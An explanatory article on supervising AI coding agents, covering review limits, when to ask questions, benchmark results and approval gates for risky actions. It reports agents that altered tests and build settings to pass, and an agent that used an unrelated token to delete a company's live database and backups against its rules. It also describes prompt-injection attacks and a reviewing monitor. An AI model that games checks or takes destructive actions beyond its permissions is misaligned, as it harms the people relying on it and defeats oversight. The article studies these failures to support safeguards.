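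As the agent improved, reviewing became the bottleneck. The agent went from 1,000 merged pull requests in three months to 1,000 every ten days. Spotify responded by letting the engineers who run a migration approve their own pull requests and by considering automatic merging for documentation changes. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that the company has merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance changes, the vast majority with no human involved. That total covers several years and includes simple changes made by scripts, and at 1,000 merges every ten days, the agent can account for only a small share of it.

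Spotify's experience shows that these controls can work at large scale, but the company sells the system and hasn't published how often merged agent changes later caused problems. Maintenance is also an easier case than new features, because the goal is usually clear and the same change recurs in many places.

### Review before merging

The final stop comes before the team merges the change. If merging also triggers a release, this review is the last chance to catch an error before it reaches users. Reviewing before the automatic checks finish wastes the reviewer's time on code that may not build.

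The best evidence for keeping a person at this point is METR's study, in which maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes without knowing whether a person or an agent had written them. Some of the rejected changes were only untidy or broke the project's conventions, but others damaged other parts of the software or didn't solve the original problem.

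The maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human changes that their projects had merged years before. After METR adjusted for this, the agents' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points lower than their rate of passing the tests. The human versions of these fixes changed only about 17 lines on average, and an agent has many more ways to go wrong in a feature of several hundred lines.

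### An example rule set

Suppose a team wants likes on its website, with notifications for authors and a page of popular posts. The work involves the database, the server and several pages, much like the features in the Waypoint study. The team could set these rules:

1. The agent first writes a plan with its assumptions, the files it expects to change and a pass-or-fail criterion for each request. Agents carried out more of the developers' requests when plans took this form. The developer spends up to 15 minutes on the plan, a judgement that falls between the study's two average review times.
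2. The run ends after 45 minutes of agent work or $8 of spending. These limits are about twice the highest averages in the study. Doubling them is a judgement, meant to avoid the early stops that Spotify had with its ten-turn limit.
3. When the change reaches 500 lines, excluding generated files, the agent gets the current part working and submits it for review. This is also a judgement, set at half the size that Google tells its engineers is usually too large.
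4. If the full tests fail twice, the work goes to the developer with the error messages. Stripe uses this limit, but without published figures the number is a judgement. The agent stops at once if it lacks a permission it needs.
5. The agent can add tests, but only the developer can approve changes to existing tests, expected outputs, build settings or software versions. Spotify's agents altered some of these to make their work pass.
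6. The agent can read any file, but it stops before changing a sixth existing file that isn't in the plan. The 34-file case is the reason for the rule, and the number is a judgement.
7. The agent submits its work once it has evidence for every criterion it can check and the tests have passed twice on the same code. The second condition saved 23% of the cost in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. The first guards against a half-built feature that passes its tests.
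8. A developer reads the change and tries the feature before merging it, even if every check has passed. METR's results support this rule, at least until the team has its own record of what reviewers find.

The harness should record which rule ended each run, so that the team can adjust the limits. If developers keep restarting runs that hit the 45-minute limit, and the agent then finishes within a few minutes, the limit is too low. If runs often end after two failed tests and the tests turn out to be wrong, the team should fix the tests before changing the limit.

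## When an agent should ask about an unclear or changed goal

Stopping points fixed in advance can't cover every doubt that comes up during a run, such as whether visitors without accounts can like posts. The agent can guess and carry on, or it can interrupt the developer. It should ask when:

chance that the guess is wrong × cost of acting on a wrong guess > cost of the question

A question mostly takes up the developer's time, because they have to read it, answer it and get back into other work. The agent also loses time if it can't do anything useful while it waits.

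### The same doubt early and late in a run

Suppose the agent would guess that visitors can't like posts, and this guess has a 20% chance of being wrong. Answering a question takes the developer five minutes. As in the calculation of review intervals, each hour of work built on a wrong guess adds 30 minutes to the correction. The next review comes two hours into the run.

| When the agent could ask | Time left until review | Correction avoided if the guess is wrong | Average saving |
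|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 6 | 114 minutes | 57 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Minute 70 | 50 minutes | 25 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Minute 102 | 18 minutes | 9 minutes | 1.8 minutes |

The agent should ask at minute 6. At minute 102, the question would take more of the developer's time than it saves, so the agent should write down its assumption for the reviewer. The time taken and the time saved are equal at minute 70.

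A question can save only work the agent hasn't done yet. If the agent guesses at minute 6 and asks at minute 102, it has already added 48 minutes to any correction.

Asking late in a run can still be worthwhile because a mistake goes uncorrected until somebody notices it, which may be long after the next review if the reviewer is likely to miss it. The agent should also ask late in a run if its next step is hard to undo.

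*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version of the rule. The agent estimates how well it would do by acting on its best guess now, and how well it could expect to do after hearing the answer. The difference is the value of the question, and the agent asks only if that value exceeds the burden on the user. If a wrong guess has probability p and would cause a loss of C, and the answer would settle the matter, the value is p × C, as in the simple rule. If the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer, the question has no value.

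The rule also shows why an agent shouldn't ask whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level. An agent that is 98% sure should still ask if a mistake would waste 40 hours, because the expected loss is 48 minutes. An agent that is only 60% sure about a shade of blue shouldn't ask if changing it later takes two minutes.

Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. None of the tasks involved coding, and the method relies on the model's own probability estimates, which may be poor.

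### Do agents notice what is missing?

An agent can apply the rule only to gaps it notices. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents notice them, using 500 real software problems. A language model shortened each problem's description, removing details such as code snippets and error messages. A second model played the user and had the full description.

The agents almost never asked questions unless explicitly prompted to. When the researchers made questions compulsory, every model solved more of the shortened problems. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered the most, reaching 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions.

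The researchers then mixed full and shortened descriptions and let the agents decide whether to ask. Claude Sonnet 4, when told only that it could ask if something was unclear, failed to ask a question on 44% of the shortened descriptions and asked needlessly on 8% of the full ones. Those rates fell to 18% and 3% when it was told that questions were critical to success. With the same prompt, Llama 3.1 asked about nearly everything, including 93% of the full descriptions, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked. A team that adds "ask if unclear" to its instructions should therefore check how its own agent responds.

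The agents also differed in what they asked. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked about four questions per problem, mostly about how the software should behave or how it was failing. Qwen 3 Coder, when forced to ask, averaged six questions, including some it could have answered from the code. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that a user might not know.

These are fairly old models, and the shortened descriptions were vaguer than most real ones. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and subtler gaps. Annotators put three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. The gaps were missing, ambiguous or contradictory requirements. For example, one software task didn't say what value a program should use when it failed to read its input. The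 agent could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions about a real gap.

The results for the software tasks were poor. The first two columns of figures show the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that concerned a real gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
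| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |

Much of the collapse follows from the design. An agent had to resolve every gap to pass, and the researchers kept only tasks that agents could almost never pass by guessing. If an agent has an independent 35% chance of asking about each of four gaps, it will ask about all four only 1.5% of the time. Even at 90% per gap, it would miss at least one gap in about a third of tasks.

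Many gaps in ordinary requests don't matter much. *LHAW* (2026) describes a method that removes details from long tasks, then runs agents on the altered tasks to classify the gaps by their effect. Some gaps make the agent fail, some lead it to a valid result that the user didn't intend, and some are benign because the agent succeeds anyway. Questions about benign gaps mostly waste the developer's time.

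### Asking before the work starts

If agents could find all the gaps in a request at the start, a developer could answer all their questions in one sitting. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement in *SWE-Clar*, using 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request for new software, could question a simulated client without limit, and then built the software alone.

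The researchers also tried other arrangements for two of the smaller models. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the software passed every test.

| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request only | 6% | 5% |
| Answers to questions before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Answers to questions before and during coding | 26% | 13% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

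Asking questions helped the agents a lot, partly because the tests required exact details that no agent could reliably guess, such as how to start the program and what form its output should take. The agents still stopped asking too soon. Across the nine models in the study, they had obtained full information about only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements on average. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks.

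Surprisingly, the two models did much worse when they could also ask questions during coding. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers as they revised their code. The agents also scored lower on a separate test of whether they understood the requirements. Nobody ran this comparison with the stronger models, which may cope better.

But agents can't find every gap before they begin. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the database, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore. In the study by Li and colleagues, the agents could inspect the supplied files before asking. Both results are therefore consistent with an agent reading the project without editing it, asking its questions, and then starting to build. It will still find some gaps later, but probably fewer.

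### What a late answer is worth

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured the effect of delaying clarification by removing a detail from a task and supplying it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that the agent typically needed with full instructions. The agent couldn't ask for the detail, so the experiment measured the value of an answer separately from the agent's skill at asking.

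These are the results when the missing detail concerned the goal, again as the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts:

| When the agent learned the goal | Tasks using online tools | Code repairs |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 83% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 86% |
| After 30% | 50% | 81% |
| After 50% | 44% | 67% |
| After 70% | 39% | 81% |
| After 90% | 39% | 71% |
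| Never | 40% | 46% |

In the tool tasks, the answer lost most of its value when it was delayed from 10% to 30% of the way through the task. Gulati and colleagues conclude that agents should confirm the goal within their first few actions. But for code repairs, even the answer that came latest was much better than none. This may be because an agent can rewrite a small repair quickly once it knows the goal, whereas a feature that other work depends on would be harder to change.

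The code figures are also rough because they come from only 21 combinations of model and task, and some repairs were so short that all five answers arrived after the first action. They support asking early, but they don't justify withholding an answer just because the run is nearly over.

Gulati and colleagues also let three models choose when to ask in 300 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude asked less often than GPT-5.2 but had a higher success rate, 11% compared with 3%. Both rates are too low to show much about whose questions were better.

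### Overconfidence and needless questions

An agent that underestimates its chance of being wrong will ask too rarely. In the example at minute 6, asking is worthwhile if the guess has more than about a 9% chance of being wrong. An agent that puts the chance at 5% when it is really 20% will carry on without asking.

Agents tend to be overconfident about their work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) compared three models' estimates of their chance of success with their results. The models succeeded on 22% to 35% of tasks, and all three overestimated their chances, whether they made the estimate before or after the work. In the paper's opening example, the estimate rises from 72% before any code is written to 78% during the work. These estimates concern whole tasks, so they don't show how well agents judge a single assumption.

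A team can use the agent's record, rather than its stated confidence, to estimate how likely its assumptions are to be wrong. If the agent lists its assumptions in every plan, the reviewer can mark which ones turned out to be wrong. If three of the last 20 assumptions about user permissions were wrong, the team can use 15% as the chance that the next one is wrong, however sure the agent is. The list won't include assumptions the agent doesn't notice it is making, so scheduled reviews are still necessary.

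Telling an agent to ask more also takes up more of developers' time. On the software tasks in HiL-Bench, only about one in four of Claude Opus 4.6's questions concerned a real gap. If each question took a developer five minutes, the developer would spend almost 20 minutes per relevant question. HiL-Bench therefore scores agents on both the share of gaps they ask about and the share of their questions that are relevant. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores only 14.5%.

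Training can improve the questions an agent asks. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions, it asked better ones and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between software and database work. *Asking What Matters* (2026) also trains models to ask better questions about software tasks, partly to reduce the burden on users.

### When the goal changes during a run

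An unclear request contains some sign that it is unclear. But if the product team switches from likes to star ratings while the agent is working, nothing in the agent's instructions will show the change. The agent could ask now and then whether anything has changed, though in ordinary tasks, goals change too rarely during a run of a few hours to justify the interruptions.

The harness can reread the task description at the start of each phase and before the agent submits its work, which takes less effort than asking a human whether the goal has changed. The agent then needs to ask only if the description has changed and the new version is unclear. This works only if somebody updates the description when the goal changes.

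An agent that learns about a change may still handle it badly. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) let agents work partway through a software task, saved the state, and continued from that point twice, once with nothing changed and once with a relevant change, such as a different goal, a newly revealed constraint, changes to a colleague's code or different tools. To succeed, the agent had to complete the current task, preserve work that was still valid, and base its decisions on up-to-date information.

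All 17 systems did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the unchanged continuations and 25% of the changed ones. Newly revealed constraints were especially hard. For these cases, 13 of the 17 systems scored zero on a measure that generally required success both with and without the change. The best system, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 16%.

Late changes hurt the strongest systems most. GPT-6 Astra scored 20 percentage points lower on the same measure when changes came at the last three of nine scheduled points than when they came at the first three. Some weaker systems did slightly better with late changes, but their scores were low throughout.

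The original tests didn't always reveal the damage. In one case, a colleague added a feature to the code while the agent was working. The agent used the feature at first, then removed it while fixing the original problem, and all 39 original tests still passed. So after a change, the reviewer should check what the agent removed as well as what it added.

Huang and colleagues also tried to help five of the weaker systems by telling the agent about the change, letting it reread the current state of the project, and removing the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised scores by 6 to 9 percentage points, and removing the old conversation gave the largest gain in four of the five. After a major change of goal, starting a new session with the revised request may be better than adding a correction to a long conversation. But the final scores were still only 11% to 18%, so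 a person should review the work soon after the change.

In other tests, the agent is usually given missing or changed requirements without having to ask. In *SWE-INTERACT*, a benchmark of 75 tasks, a simulated user starts with an incomplete request, reviews the agent's plan and files, and reveals or revises requirements as the work proceeds. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) adds requirements in rounds, and the agent must satisfy all the active ones before it receives the next. These tests are closer to ordinary development, but they test whether an agent can use new information more than whether it would have asked for it.

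### How often agents stop in practice

The largest study of real use is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The company analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, timing each turn from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, but the longest turns grew longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes. It fell somewhat after mid-January, when the number of users was growing fast and people were returning from holidays.

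Turn length grew smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users were gradually trusting the agent with more, and that models could already work more independently than people let them. Turn length is an imperfect measure of independence, though, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each step. But the tool asks for approval by default, so some users may just have changed a setting. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early.

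The company used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by cause. These were the common reasons:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
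| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Few interruptions changed the requirements. If people interrupt 5% to 9% of turns and 5% of those interruptions change the requirements, this happens in about one turn in 220 to 400. Goals change more often than that, because someone who changes their mind can wait for a 45-second turn to end. People interrupted over six times as often to supply context or corrections as to change the requirements, and the agent might have gotten some of that information earlier by asking a good question.

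In Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it. This suggests it can detect some of its own uncertainty, but the study doesn't show whether it stopped at the right moments. Some questions may have been unnecessary, and the data don't show how often it guessed when it should have asked. Features such as plan mode may also have affected the counts. Anthropic's staff couldn't read the sessions to check Claude's classifications, and the data cover only one company's product.

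The low rate of questions is less concerning because most turns are short. With the figures from the worked example, a wrong guess at the start of a 45-second turn adds less than half a minute to the correction. In most turns, the agent should therefore make a reasonable guess and show the result. Questions matter much more in the rare turns that last 45 minutes, or when the user doesn't look closely at the result and the guess carries over into later turns.

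Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions on average, though sometimes over 100. People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. When Claude made most of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per turn, compared with eight when the user controlled the details.

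That division of work suggests that an agent should ask first about gaps in the goal. A developer who has chosen what to build probably wants to hear about those, but may be happy for the agent to choose a file name. The June study leaves out sessions that ran without a person present. These make up a substantial share of use, and a wrong guess probably lasts longest in them.

### Learning when a developer wants to hear from the agent

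Developers differ in how often they want an agent to check in. About half of the 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* preferred check-ins at key milestones. The most common worries among all 21 were subtle bugs that get past review (13 users) and losing their own understanding of the code (12).

Hedwig tries to learn these preferences from which proposed actions a developer approves, rejects or corrects. It scores each new action on 13 features, such as the size of the change, how much other code it could affect, and past rejections of similar changes. Depending on the score, it proceeds silently, proceeds but marks the action for later inspection, or stops to ask. Developers can also set fixed rules that the learned scores can't override. Separately, the agent can stop when it is unsure about a design choice.

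The researchers tested Hedwig on two small tasks with 11 edits in all, using invented histories for a cautious and a permissive developer. For the cautious developer, an AI judge decided that four edits needed a check-in. Hedwig checked in on all four and on two others that didn't need it. Claude Code, with the same preferences written in its instructions, checked in on two of the four and no others. For the permissive developer, who needed no check-ins, Hedwig stopped four times and Claude Code never did.

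That is too little evidence to choose between them. The researchers ran each condition once, no real developers took part, and Hedwig started with a history of decisions that Claude Code didn't have. Learning from approvals is also risky, because if a tired developer approves changes without reading them, the system may start asking less often.

### Grouping questions while work continues

Once a developer has stopped to answer one question, answering a second takes little extra time. Suppose the interruption takes four of the five minutes and the answer takes one. Three questions then take 15 minutes if asked separately, but seven if asked together. Grouping also makes smaller doubts worth raising. In the example at minute 6, a separate question is worth asking if the agent's guess has at least a 9% chance of being wrong, but the threshold is only about 2% for a question added to an existing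 group.

An agent shouldn't delay an important question just to send it with others. It can ask the question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. For the like button, it could build the version for people with accounts while it waits for an answer about visitors. If nearly everything depends on the answer, it should stop or switch to another task. It can also proceed on its best guess if the choice is easy to reverse, as long as it records the guess.

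Working while waiting for an answer also carries a risk. Li and colleagues found that the two models they tested did worse when questions and coding overlapped. They recommend that an agent update its written requirements, plan and checks whenever an answer changes an assumption. For example, if the developer replies that visitors can like posts without an account, the agent should first change the plan and add a test that a visitor can like a post, then look for code that assumes everyone has an account.

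## When an agent should get approval for a risky action

An agent can understand the goal and write correct code but still do serious damage while working. It could run a database command that deletes the site's posts, copy a password into a public log, restart a server that customers are using, or test the weekly email by sending it to every user. Reviewing the finished code would not reveal these mistakes, because the code itself is correct.

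*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 207 of them, the agent had done harm or somebody had demonstrated an attack. The agent overwrote or altered files in 44% of these cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project folder, where a code reviewer wouldn't normally look. In 68% of the cases where the report showed how the agent reacted, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. People tend to post about dramatic failures, so these figures describe the kinds of harm, not how often agents cause it.

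### A deletion that took nine seconds

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes an agent that ran into a failed login during a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. To do so, it searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane's team had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the agent to delete any volume. The agent deleted the volume with a single call, and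 the whole episode took nine seconds.

The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When asked afterwards to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but the written rule didn't prevent the deletion.

The missing approval step was at Railway, the provider. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, explains that a person who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the API took effect immediately and without confirmation. Crane doesn't say how PocketOS had configured Cursor's approval settings, so it isn't clear whether Cursor should have required approval too.

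Crane restored a three-month-old backup, and rental companies spent a Saturday morning serving customers whose bookings were missing. Railway later recovered the data and now delays every deletion, including deletions of backups, by 48 hours.

The second case is disputed. In December 2025, Amazon's tool for tracking cloud costs reportedly failed for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* records reports that the company's coding agent, Kiro, deleted and recreated part of the environment after engineers let it make changes. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool or with manual work. Either way, according to The Decoder, the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which the company would normally require. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to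 production systems, the ones customers use.

### Why elapsed time is a poor trigger

A developer who checked on the PocketOS agent every ten minutes would almost certainly have been too late to prevent the damage. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes another, alleged case in which the damage took less than two minutes. No practical review interval is short enough to prevent such losses, and an agent can cause one as easily in its first minute as in its third hour.

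A timer also interrupts harmless work. An agent that edits an isolated copy of the code for three hours may never do anything that needs permission. The risky action itself should therefore trigger the request for approval, and the harness has to hold the action until someone approves or rejects it.

### Sorting actions by how hard they are to undo

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of action, from R0 to R4. The table gives the criteria and suggested rules for each class, with examples from the like button.

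| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Reading the code that displays posts | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state that the agent has the right to restore | Editing a file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, that gives an acceptable result | Adding a table to the test database, which the agent can remove | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
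| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who can log in to the database | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery isn't possible | Emailing every user | Never act alone |

A person can still explicitly authorise an R4 action. An action counts as R1 only if it meets three conditions: the system has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. An action with a log of its changes may meet only the first condition. A sent message is R4 even if the agent can delete it, since someone may have read it.

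An action's risk class depends on the surrounding system as well as the command. At Railway, a volume deleted through the website could be recovered for 48 hours, but one deleted through the API was deleted immediately. A single risk label for "delete volume" would have been wrong for one of the two.

Reversibility also leaves out how many people an action affects. Suppose an agent breaks the payment page and restores it from a saved copy ten minutes later. Customers still couldn't pay during those ten minutes. Teams should therefore also grade actions by whether they affect only the agent's own copy, systems that colleagues share, or customers and other outsiders. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades actions by both reversibility and consequence. It treats drafting code as fully reversible and opening a pull request as reversible, but puts deploying to production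 and changing permissions in an irreversible class. Waghmare and Sufi put access changes one step lower, in R3. A team with a well-tested way to restore the previous version might reasonably put an ordinary deployment lower still.

The difficulty of recovery varies just as much. Among the cases with known outcomes in Zhong and colleagues' study, 31% were easy to reverse, 29% took the user substantial effort, and 40% involved permanent loss of some or all of the data.

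Assigning the classes takes judgement. When Sufi rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only half of the ratings matched the draft labels, and nearly all the others were higher than the draft. A team will probably have similar disagreements, so it should write down why it thinks an action is recoverable and treat unfamiliar actions as R4 until somebody has checked them.

### What 203 developers do with approval requests

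Requiring approval protects a system only if the approver looks at the request. The most detailed evidence on this comes from the survey by Wu and colleagues at North Carolina State University and the University of Oklahoma.

The researchers recruited developers over five weeks in August and September 2026, through social media posts and referrals (mainly on LinkedIn) and through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Everyone with a valid response could receive $6. Of 583 submissions, the researchers removed 122 that were incomplete, duplicated, written by bots or otherwise invalid, then 251 completed suspiciously fast, and seven more after reading the responses. Of the remaining 203 respondents, about two-thirds lived in the United States, half used agents every day, and 79% used Claude Code.

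Developers in the survey reported how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. Overall, 64% often did so for at least one kind, and the share was similar among careful code reviewers (61%). For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems were also less careful than others about six of the seven kinds of action. These are correlations, and busy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

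Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to check requests less closely. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much freedom agents had, compared with 2% for differences between activities such as testing and planning. On a team without shared rules, the protection of the live database may therefore depend mostly on whose agent is running.

Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of what changed, were less likely to carelessly approve four kinds of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

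Developers described their own behavior from memory, so they may have forgotten details or made themselves sound more careful than they are. The sample wasn't random, and the strict screening may have removed some honest fast readers. The survey also didn't ask which commands developers had approved in advance, and approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can be sensible. The 64% therefore measures habit and doesn't show how many dangerous actions got through.

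### What frequent prompts do to attention

Most of these developers did want the agent to consult them at certain moments, such as before it touched critical code (65%) or when its instructions were unclear (57%), but these requests are narrower than asking to approve every command.

The survey didn't count prompts, so it can't show that frequent ones cause careless approval, but other evidence suggests they do. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and becoming less careful over time. Zhong and colleagues found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of their 290 reports, because some users had turned off prompts altogether to avoid answering hundreds in a session. Experienced Claude Code users also turn on automatic approval more often than new users.

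A short calculation shows how much inattention matters:

value of a request = chance that the action is wrong × cost of recovery × chance that the developer notices

To take an example with invented figures, suppose an agent is about to delete old records from a live database. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it has selected the wrong records, and replacing those records would take 200 hours. Answering the agent's request for approval would take the developer one minute.

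| Situation | Value of the request |
|---|---|
| The developer would notice half of such mistakes | 6 minutes |
| The developer would notice one in twenty | 36 seconds |
| The developer would notice half, but an undo takes ten minutes | 0.3 seconds |

An agent clearly should ask an attentive developer for approval before a dangerous deletion. If the developer has already answered forty harmless prompts that afternoon and barely reads the next one, the request isn't worth the minute it takes, even though the deletion is just as dangerous. Removing the harmless prompts would restore much of the request's value. If the deletion can be undone, the agent has little reason to ask.

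A team can also cut too many approval prompts. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when different policies would have paused the agent. In 1,209 ordinary runs, a policy of asking about only the most severe actions would have produced 1,087 pauses, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that separated reading from writing. In 29 other runs, an attacker's hidden instructions had led the agent to a harmful action that the researchers could identify. The narrower policy would have stopped nine of these actions, and the read/write rule would have stopped 18.

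Their own policy, which also required approval before the agent could send anything out after reading data, would have stopped all 29 with only nine more pauses than the read/write rule. The extra 11 count only if visiting a web page is treated as a way to leak data, and the runs all came from one older model. Still, the comparison suggests that which actions require approval matters more than how often the agent pauses.

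### OpenAI's Auto-review

Another way to reduce approval prompts is to have a second agent answer most of them. OpenAI added this to its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and early results.

Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that the harness enforces, where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands but can't use the network. When an action would cross that boundary, the harness ordinarily asks the user for approval. With Auto-review, a separate agent approves or denies the action instead, after considering the user's request, the security policy and the action's likely effect. This reviewer only has to judge the action, whereas the first agent has to finish the task and so may treat the boundary as an obstacle.

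OpenAI illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from its own use:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox, with no approval needed | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

With manual approval, a person would have had to review all 720 requests. At 20 seconds each, that would take four hours, while reviewing three requests takes a minute. OpenAI puts the overall reduction at about 200 times.

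The researchers estimated false alarms by giving Auto-review real requests that users had approved. It denied 0.9% of them. Some of those denials may have been right, since users don't always read what they approve.

Dangerous requests are rare in real use, so the researchers used artificial ones to measure how many Auto-review missed. It caught 90.3% of cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible. It caught 99.3% of cases in which hidden instructions were meant to make the agent run hostile code or send out secrets. On a harder set of tests, where it had to object to at least one action in a run, it succeeded 96.1% of the time.

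The 90.3% figure is the most relevant one for accidents like the one at PocketOS, where no attacker was involved. At that rate, almost one in ten such actions would go through. If one in every thousand boundary requests were dangerous in this way, 10,000 requests would include ten dangerous ones, and Auto-review would stop nine. It would also deny about 90 harmless ones, so only about one denial in eleven would be correct. That is tolerable because most false alarms don't reach a person. Codex gets a reason with each denial, and in more than half of cases it finds an acceptable alternative by itself.

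The results show that Auto-review is far less disruptive than human approval, and a developer who gets three requests instead of 720 is more likely to read them. They don't show that it is safer, because nobody has tested how many of the same dangerous requests a tired developer would catch. OpenAI tested its own product, mostly on its own staff's work, and doesn't present it as a guarantee. Its testers found that the reviewer approved some commands it should have stopped. The reviewer also never sees what happens inside the sandbox.

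### Sandboxes, permissions, backups and undo

In OpenAI's example, the sandbox let 93% of actions proceed without any decision, so it prevented many more prompts than Auto-review did. The other safeguards also work whether or not anyone is paying attention, but none of them prevents every harm.

| Safeguard | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Confines mistakes to a limited area | Damage inside that area, and work that needs outside access |
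| Restricted permissions | Make some actions impossible | Damage within the permissions, and errors in setting them |
| Backups and undo | Make changes and deletions easier to reverse | Leaked secrets and sent messages |
| Reviewing agent | Judges many requests without interrupting anyone | The dangerous actions it misses |
| Human approval | Brings in knowledge the agent lacks | Requests that people approve without reading |

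A sandbox can block legitimate work and still allow harmful actions. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes blocked legitimate tests and builds, and that harnesses then offered to rerun the command without protection. Repeated offers led some users to turn the sandbox off. Even when the sandbox was working, agents could delete any project file they were allowed to edit.

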